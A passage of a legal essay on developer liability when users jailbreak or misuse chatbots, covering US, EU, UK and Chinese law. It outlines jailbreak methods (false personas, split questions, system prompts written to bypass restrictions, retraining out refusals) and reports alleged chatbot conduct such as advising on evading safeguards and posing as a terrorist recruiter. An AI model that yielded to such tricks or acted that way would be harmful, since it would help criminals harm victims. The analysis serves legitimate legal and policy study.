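Uthmeier's office did not release the full text, so it isn't clear what "participates" would mean. If prosecutors had to prove that someone at the company intended or recklessly risked the crime, the law would mostly add new penalties. If useful answers from the chatbot were enough, a company could be convicted even if the user had spent weeks defeating good safeguards. The law might also cover an integrator that controls only the system prompt and other settings and can't retrain the model.

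The Constitution prohibits retroactive criminal laws, so whatever Florida's legislature passes can't be used to punish OpenAI for the 2025 shooting.

### The argument for leaving neutral tools alone

The opposing view is that people who make a general-purpose tool shouldn't be criminally liable when someone else misuses it. Just Security recounts that Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said in an August 2025 speech that developers of neutral tools who have no criminal intent should generally not be responsible for other people's misuse of them. The speech was about digital currencies, but he added that the law is "technology neutral".

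Criminal punishment is supposed to express blame, so it is poorly suited to a company that tried to stop the crime. The threat of conviction might also lead developers to make their chatbots refuse many more harmless requests. Victims can still sue for negligence even if developers face no criminal liability. Ramsden and Loring note that courts have long been wary of making intermediaries monitor everyone's speech or suppress lawful but troubling conversations.

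Uthmeier disputes that a chatbot is neutral. When he announced his proposal, he said that "AI is not a silent tool", according to MLex's *Tech companies should be liable for chatbot-assisted crimes, Florida AG says* (2026). He is right that a chatbot can do more for a criminal than a hammer or an internet connection. But Galeotti's argument depends on the developer's intent, not on how much the tool does, and a chatbot can give a murderer partisan, detailed help against the wishes of everyone who built it.

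The argument is weakest when a developer knows who is misusing its tool and how. It also has limited legal force, because a federal official's speech doesn't bind state prosecutors such as Florida's, and federal prosecutors have charged people who write software. Two weeks before Galeotti spoke, a jury in New York convicted Roman Storm, a developer of the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

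### A Chinese prosecution over system prompts

In September 2025 a district court in Shanghai sentenced two men behind the companion app Alien Chat to prison over its chatbot's output, one for four years and the other for 18 months. It convicted them of producing obscene material for profit. The app had about 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 had paid a total of more than 3.6 million yuan, roughly $500,000. Examiners looked at 12,495 passages of chat from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 of them, or 29 per cent, as obscene.

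The men had built their app on another company's language model, so they were integrators rather than developers of the model. The court found that they had written and revised system prompts to get around the model's restrictions. In effect, they had jailbroken it for all their customers. A higher court in Shanghai began hearing their appeal in January 2026. The defence argued that the prompts were meant to make the companions more lifelike and emotionally responsive, not to produce pornography.

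The disputed prompts are the kind of evidence an American prosecutor would want. The company writes the system prompt itself, so the prompt is much better evidence of intent than anything the chatbot later wrote. An instruction to ignore the model's rules on sex would be hard to explain innocently, while an instruction to be affectionate would prove little. Investigators can also run the same model with and without the prompt to see how much difference it made.

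The case is not a precedent for punishing a developer whose safeguards a user defeated. The offence was producing the material, not helping a customer commit a crime, and China's obscenity laws cover far more than American ones do. But the case does show that a jailbreak written by the company is evidence that it intended the output, whereas a user's jailbreak usually suggests the opposite. An integrator that deliberately disabled a model's refusals to help with fraud, and then sold the service to fraudsters, would probably be in serious legal trouble in the United States too.

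### British terrorism law and chatbots

British law can punish a chatbot user at an earlier stage than American law generally does. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist can be a crime unless the person has a reasonable excuse. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot and saves its bomb instructions may therefore be guilty before planning an attack, and prosecutors don't have to link the user to any organisation.

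Britain's terrorism laws are much harder to apply to the company. The Terrorism Act 2006 makes it a crime to encourage terrorism, or to train someone in skills knowing that the person intends to use them for terrorism. Both offences assume that a person made the statement or gave the instruction. In early 2024 Jonathan Hall, the lawyer who independently reviews the country's terrorism laws, described how one of the chatbots he tested on Character.AI had posed as a leader of Islamic State and tried to recruit him. Hall pointed out that only human beings can commit terrorism offences, and that it was hard to identify anyone legally responsible for what the chatbot had written. He argued that new laws would be needed if people went on training terrorist chatbots.

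In his annual report published in 2025, Hall recommended that the government consider making it a crime to create or possess a computer program designed to stir up racial or religious hatred. This resembled a proposal then before Parliament to ban AI tools made for generating sexual images of children. Both offences would depend on the tool's purpose, so prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that its maker knew about a particular attack.

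Such an offence could cover someone who builds a chatbot to preach for Islamic State and puts it online for strangers to talk to. It wouldn't cover the developer of a general chatbot that a user has persuaded to do the same, because the developer didn't design it for that purpose. The difficult cases would be integrators whose services let users create their own characters. The user who writes the extremist character has designed something to spread hatred, but the company has supplied the model, the website and the audience, and may not know the character exists until somebody reports it.

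## Legal protections for developers and duties set by statute

A victim can prove every part of a claim and still lose if the law protects the developer. American developers rely mainly on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act and the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech for this protection. Legislatures have also begun to impose duties on developers, and a breach can make a victim's claim easier to prove.

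### Section 230 and who wrote the answer

In 1995, a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. A rival that didn't moderate had escaped liability, so a company was safer if it ignored what its users wrote. Congress removed that incentive in 1996 by passing Section 230, whose central sentence forbids treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that "another information content provider" supplied. If someone posts a threat on Facebook, the victim can sue the person who wrote it but generally can't sue Meta.

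Section 230's protection depends on somebody else having provided the information. The statute's definition of a provider includes anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of it. Bomb instructions that a chatbot composes for one user didn't exist until the model wrote them, so the natural reading is that the developer provided them at least in part. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that Section 230 would not protect chatbots, GZERO Media reports. Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote the law, also opposed extending it to chatbots, according to the Brown Political Review, though none of these opinions binds a court.

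Developers can respond that Section 230 still protects them because a chatbot only reworks what other people wrote. On this view, the model learned from their text and responds to the user's request, much as a search engine selects and excerpts other people's pages without losing its protection. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website loses protection when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The site lost protection for requiring users to answer discriminatory questions but kept it for a blank comment box. A developer would compare its chatbot to the comment box, since the criminal purpose comes from the user.

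This argument works best when the chatbot quotes a web page or translates a manual that the user pasted in. It is much weaker when the chatbot combines hundreds of sources into a plan that none of them contained. A court rejected a similar argument in a case against the data company LiveRamp, which sold dossiers on individuals. According to Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, the court found that LiveRamp was itself a provider of the dossiers because it was partly responsible for creating them.

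Few Section 230 rulings concern generative AI, and the best known are about social media companies. Crowell & Moring describes several from the federal trial court in Northern California. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), the court held that a website doesn't lose Section 230 protection by using AI to moderate users' posts. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), it found that Section 230 might not cover a platform that uses AI to improve or rewrite advertisements. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out that *Bouck* was only a ruling on a motion to dismiss and doesn't bind other courts. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) nevertheless finds courts increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 at that stage in generative AI cases.

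As of early December 2026, no appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own answers. Developers seem unsure whether it does. Character.AI didn't raise Section 230 in the suit over a 14-year-old's suicide, and a commentator told Fortune (2025) that this was a kind of admission that the defence probably wouldn't work. OpenAI listed it among its defences in the *Raine* case.

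Even a court that accepted the Section 230 defence might apply it to only some of a victim's claims. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a federal appeals court let a woman sue a modelling website for not warning her that rapists were using it to find victims, because her claim concerned what the company knew rather than anything it had published. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can describe their claim about the failure to call the police in the same way. Claims about design have also survived, as in April 2026, when the highest court in Massachusetts let the state pursue Meta over features of Instagram that allegedly harm children, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026).

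A jailbreak usually does little to help the developer under Section 230. A user who gets an answer by claiming to be a novelist supplies none of the instructions in it. The result may be different if the user wrote most of the dangerous text and asked the chatbot to correct the spelling. A user who splits a task into innocent questions and assembles the answers also contributes something important. But the user and the developer can both be providers of the same information, so the developer has to show that its own contribution was trivial.

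Section 230 doesn't block federal prosecutions, but it overrides conflicting state laws, including criminal ones, so OpenAI could raise it as a defense if Florida brought charges.

### Whether a chatbot's answer is protected speech

The First Amendment stops American courts from making people pay damages for protected speech. To use it, a developer must first persuade the court that a chatbot's answer is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over the 14-year-old's suicide, the company compared its characters' words to dialogue in films and video games. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She thought the company hadn't explained why words that a language model strings together should count as speech.

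Her ruling was provisional, and because the case later settled, no higher court will review it. The ruling is also open to criticism. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to request foreign communist propaganda before the post office would deliver it. The Court relied on the readers' right to receive the material and didn't need to decide whether its foreign authors had any rights. A person who asks a chatbot about the history of terrorism has a similar interest in the answer, even if no human wrote it.

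It is hard to say whose speech a chatbot's answer is. The model has no constitutional rights. The developer can compare its training choices to an editor's, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated a social media company's selection of posts as expression. But in a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted that this would still hold if the company left the selection to an AI and no person made the judgments behind it. A chatbot developer sets general rules and rarely knows what the model will write.

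If the answer is speech, the developer can next invoke *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). The Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech at a rally and held that a state can't punish someone for advocating crime unless the speaker intends to bring about imminent lawless action and the words are likely to produce it. Few chatbot cases would satisfy that test, because most users ask their questions days or months before the crime. In the Florida State University case, the question about the shotgun came only three minutes before the shooting, but nobody at OpenAI intended the answer to cause an attack.

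The *Brandenburg* test concerns advocacy, however, and a detailed answer to a technical question advocates nothing, so *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) is the more important precedent. Paladin had published *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. A man hired by Lawrence Horn followed it closely when he murdered Horn's former wife, their disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland in 1993. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding the murders. A trial judge dismissed the case under *Brandenburg*, but a federal appeals court reinstated it, holding that the First Amendment doesn't protect a publisher that gives murderers detailed instructions and intends them to be followed. Paladin settled before trial.

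To get a quick ruling in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, the publisher agreed that the court could assume it knew and intended that criminals would use its book. The appeals court suggested that the First Amendment might prevent liability where a publisher merely foresaw misuse, since otherwise the author of a chemistry textbook could be liable for a poisoning. A chatbot developer is unlikely to make the same concession. It can argue that *Rice* helps only victims who can prove intent, and most negligence claims allege much less.

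The victim can reply that a negligence suit over a missing safeguard is not about a message. In *Weirum*, the radio contest case, California's highest court rejected a free-speech defence because the station had created a physical danger, even though it had done so with words. This reply is more convincing when a developer failed to close a dangerous account than when it failed to filter certain subjects, because the purpose of such a filter is to stop people from receiving particular content. The parties in the Florida State University litigation are already arguing about the First Amendment, but no ruling on it had been reported there by early December 2026.

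In a free-speech defence, a jailbreak is good evidence that the developer didn't intend to help the criminal, which distinguishes the developer from Paladin. But it also weakens the defence, because a company that trained its model to refuse a request can't easily claim that the answer was its own chosen message. The company would have to rely mainly on the user's right to receive the answer, and a user who lied to get help with a murder has a weak claim to that right. Its best argument is then that if one jailbreak could cost it millions, it might stop answering honest novelists and historians, whose rights are much stronger.

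### The new European rules on defective products

The European Union is replacing its 1985 law on defective products with *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, a date settled by a correction published in May 2026. The old law still covers earlier products, so a claim over a model released in November 2026 might fall under the 1985 rules even if the crime took place in 2028. This cutoff could be hard to apply to chatbots because developers update them all the time. The Directive's recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, treat a product as new when an update changes it substantially. A completely new model probably meets that standard, but a small adjustment to a classifier probably doesn't.

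A directive works through national laws, and not every country has passed one. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the German parliament passed its law in October and that it applies from 9 December. Austria is late. As of 4 December, its government hadn't put a bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. An Austrian victim normally can't enforce the Directive itself against a private company. Austrian courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as possible, and the victim might be able to sue the state for the delay.

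The European Union's Directive treats software as a product, a point debated in American law. Its recitals include AI systems and cover software whether it runs on a device or is accessed through the cloud, but they exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. A developer could therefore still argue that the harm from bomb instructions comes from information rather than a product, as the publisher of the mushroom encyclopedia did in the United States. The recitals partly answer this argument by requiring that the maker of a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

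A victim has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, considering its reasonably foreseeable use. It isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a rival's stronger classifier would not prove a defect by itself.

The recitals are less clear about jailbreaks. Foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as misuse by inattentive machine operators and children. Another recital, about obvious malfunctions, refers to use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Building a bomb is not lawful, so a developer can argue that the public isn't entitled to expect a chatbot to withstand criminals. The victim can answer that the safeguards exist to stop criminals from misusing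 the chatbot, and that the binding article on defects mentions foreseeable use without requiring it to be lawful.

If the victim wins that argument, the attacker's crime gives the developer little defence, because under Article 13 a manufacturer's liability isn't reduced when a third party also helped cause the damage. The recitals give the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity flaw. Jailbreaking is similar, although a hacker usually attacks the product's owner, whereas a jailbreaker uses the product to harm someone else. The victim must still prove that the defect caused the damage, so a developer could escape liability by showing that the attacker already had the same instructions.

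Under the Directive, once a claim looks plausible, a court can also order the developer to disclose relevant records, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The recitals mention cases in which a claimant would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

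A developer can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced knowledge available while the developer controlled the product. This defence is unlikely to work for a jailbreak that was already circulating online. It also depends on whether the defect could be discovered, not whether it could be fixed, so a developer gains little by arguing that no model can be made jailbreak-proof. That fact is more useful earlier in the case, as evidence of how much safety the public can reasonably expect.

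Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. The small building firm that the swindler Carl cheated would have no claim, since it is a business and lost only money. A developer can't use its terms of service to limit what it owes a victim, and the new German law also drops the old cap on damages, according to BVMed's *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). If the developer is based outside the EU, the victim may be able to sue its importer or authorised representative.

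The Directive doesn't cover free and open-source software unless someone supplies it in the course of a business. A company that retrains a downloaded model to stop refusing and then offers it to the public can become liable as its manufacturer. A criminal who retrains a copy only for private use hasn't put it on the market, so the victim can seek compensation only from the criminal and perhaps the original developer. The developer can argue that the defect arose after the model left its control.

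### The AI Act and the directive that the EU abandoned

The EU's AI Act regulates developers directly. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that the leading models exceed. Developers of such models must test them, including by deliberately attacking them, reduce the serious risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

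The industry code that accompanies the Act focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A developer could follow it closely and still have no safeguard to stop its chatbot from answering a school shooter's questions about a shotgun.

The Act gives victims no general right to compensation, but it could help them indirectly. Under the Product Liability Directive, courts presume a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. If a developer never tested whether its model would help people make nerve agents, and someone then used it to make one, a victim would have a strong argument for the presumption. It isn't yet clear whether the Act's duties on general-purpose models count as product safety requirements under the Directive.

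The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have given victims access to evidence about some high-risk systems, and courts would sometimes have presumed that a company's fault caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025, Law360 reports. Businesses and others who fall outside the Product Liability Directive therefore still rely on each country's ordinary law. In Germany, that law gives little protection to someone who loses only money through another person's carelessness.

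### California and New York

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system, including integrators, from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It will rarely decide a jailbreak case, because the developer blames the user rather than the AI, and the law expressly still allows arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. It matters more when a chatbot provides something the user didn't ask for, such as the advice on evading safeguards that the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs attribute to ChatGPT.

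SB 53, which took effect at the same time, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example because a model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass harm. The Tumbler Ridge attack was far below that threshold.

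Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But a victim can use a developer's published plan as evidence in a lawsuit. If the developer promised to test its classifiers against known jailbreaks before each release and didn't, a jury could find that it failed to meet its own standard. This gives developers a reason to make their plans vague, which the duty to publish was supposed to prevent.

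New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, was amended to resemble California's law more closely and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report safety incidents, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Victims can't sue under it either. Neither state's law has settled who pays when an ordinary criminal jailbreaks a chatbot.

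### What Congress might change

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let victims, states and the federal government sue in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. A company that integrates another developer's AI system could be liable if it substantially changed the system. Companies could not use their contracts to waive users' rights, and states could still adopt stronger protections. The bill would settle whether a chatbot is a product, but victims would still have to overcome defenses based on the attacker's crime and the First Amendment.

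The bill doesn't appear to have passed either chamber, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Durbin retires from the Senate at the same time, so another senator would have to reintroduce it with Hawley. A 2023 bill by Hawley, which Fortune reported would have excluded generative AI from Section 230, also stalled.

The Trump administration, by contrast, has tried to limit state regulation of AI. In a December 2025 executive order, the president told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a federal law to override them. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and the Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop an earlier plan to block state AI regulation. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalising developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. Depending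 on its wording, such a law could end suits like Florida's and perhaps many private claims.

No law of this kind appears to have passed by early December 2026, and states kept suing OpenAI that autumn. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, which makes a broad liability shield less likely. So far, the federal government has used its power over developers mostly through executive action, such as its order that Anthropic restrict Fable 5.

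### A safe harbour for certified developers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting certified developers from tort suits over harm that users cause by misusing their models. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. Developers could choose to seek certification by joining one of these bodies, meeting its standards and undergoing an audit every year. A developer would lose the protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the commission could revoke the licence of a private body that ignored violations.

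Ball mainly argues that AI is becoming a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. People who lose money to phone fraud can't sue the phone company, because almost every human activity, good or bad, now uses a phone. Ball argues that intelligence has even broader uses, so nearly every misuse of it is foreseeable. If foreseeability made developers liable, they would have to pay for much of the harm people do to one another.

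The comparison with phone companies is a good argument against making developers pay for every crime, but it is weaker against negligence claims, because a developer that took reasonable care isn't liable for negligence even if the crime was entirely predictable. A chatbot may also write the fraudster's script, which a phone company doesn't do, and the developer can often block this at a modest cost.

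Ball's practical objections to lawsuits are harder to dismiss. He argues that juries with no technical knowledge would set safety standards through whichever cases reached them. Lawyers also tend to sue the richest company instead of the one most at fault. Ball gives the example of Manus, an agent that a Chinese start-up built partly on an Anthropic model. If Manus caused harm, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, whatever its share of the blame. Publishers of model weights would find lawsuits particularly hard to defend against, because a plaintiff can always point out that a closed model could have had more safeguards.

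Ball adds that only about half the money awarded in American tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. That comparison weakens the proposal, because the vaccine scheme pays injured people and the safe harbour wouldn't. A victim of ordinary carelessness by a certified developer could sue only the criminal, who may have no money. A compensation fund paid for by the certified companies would fix this.

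The safe harbour would give developers a strong reason to reach the certified standard and little reason to go beyond it. Because developers would choose their certifier, they might also look for the most lenient one, much as banks before the 2008 financial crisis chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. The threat of losing a licence would limit this only if the commission noticed it in time. Annual audits would also lag behind working jailbreaks, which can spread in an afternoon.

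### The case for strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer would pay for certain harms no matter how careful it had been. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has argued for applying this rule to the training and deployment of advanced AI, as courts already do to blasting with explosives. The EU's recitals describe liability without fault as the only adequate way to divide the risks of modern technology fairly.

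The main advantage of strict liability is that it gives developers a reason to take useful precautions even when no court would notice their absence. A jury can see whether a company used a classifier, but not how hard its engineers looked for new jailbreaks. Strict liability also makes it less risky to keep honest records, because a company that has to pay anyway is hurt less by documents showing it knew about a weakness than it would be in a negligence case.

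Strict liability may lead developers to withhold products that do more good than harm. For example, a feature might earn its developer $20 million a year and be worth $50 million to users beyond what they pay, while criminals use it to cause $30 million of harm despite every sensible safeguard. Under negligence, the careful developer pays nothing and offers the feature, and society gains $40 million a year. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $10 million a year, so it withdraws the feature unless it can charge more. But if the extra value to users were only $5 million, the feature would do more harm than good, and the developer would still offer it under negligence but withdraw it under strict liability.

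Strict liability works badly for the largest disasters. A company worth $5 billion can't pay for $100 billion of harm, so liability beyond what it is worth gives it no further reason to be careful. Weil proposes requiring insurance and allowing punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to a catastrophe. Insurers might then demand better safeguards, but they would have to price a risk for which they have almost no data.

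For jailbreaks, a compromise seems better than either proposal. Certification could create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which a victim could overturn by proving that the company knew of a working jailbreak and didn't fix it in a reasonable time. Florida already has a similar rule for products in general, under which juries presume that a product wasn't defective if it met the relevant government safety codes, unless the plaintiff proves otherwise. The case for strict liability is stronger when the chatbot helps with weapons of mass harm, because the possible harm is enormous and few honest users would lose anything.

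### One bombing under three legal systems

Suppose Nora's attacker got his bomb instructions in 2027 by telling a chatbot he was a demolition engineer. The model was new that year. A researcher had reported the same trick two months earlier, and the developer hadn't acted. As before, an American jury puts her losses at $10 million and the developer's share of the fault at 15 per cent, and the attacker has no money.

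| | California | Florida | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What she must prove** | Carelessness or a defective design | Carelessness or a defective design | A defect, but not carelessness |
| **Protection for online services** | Section 230 probably fails, but the law is unsettled | Same | EU law protects hosts of users' content, so probably fails |
| **Free speech** | Unsettled | Unsettled, though Judge Conway's ruling helps her | Unlikely to decide the case |
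| **Effect of the attacker's crime** | May break the chain of causation | May break the chain of causation | Doesn't reduce liability once she proves a defect that helped cause her injuries |
| **What the developer pays if she wins** | $4.9 million in a negligence case | $10 million or $1.5 million, depending on whether the 1997 rule on crimes applies | All her financial losses, plus a much smaller sum for pain |

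Nora might win most easily in Germany, if the court accepts that a chatbot should withstand such a simple lie from a criminal. She would probably receive the largest award in Florida. In both American states, the unanswered report would be her best evidence of carelessness. The report would matter less in Germany, where she needs to show only that the product was unsafe, but it would help her prove that the weakness was discoverable.

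Under Ball's proposal, a certified developer would owe the victim nothing unless its two months of inaction amounted to gross negligence or the certifier had already withdrawn the developer's protection. Strict liability would require the developer to compensate her even if it had started work on a fix within an hour of receiving the report.
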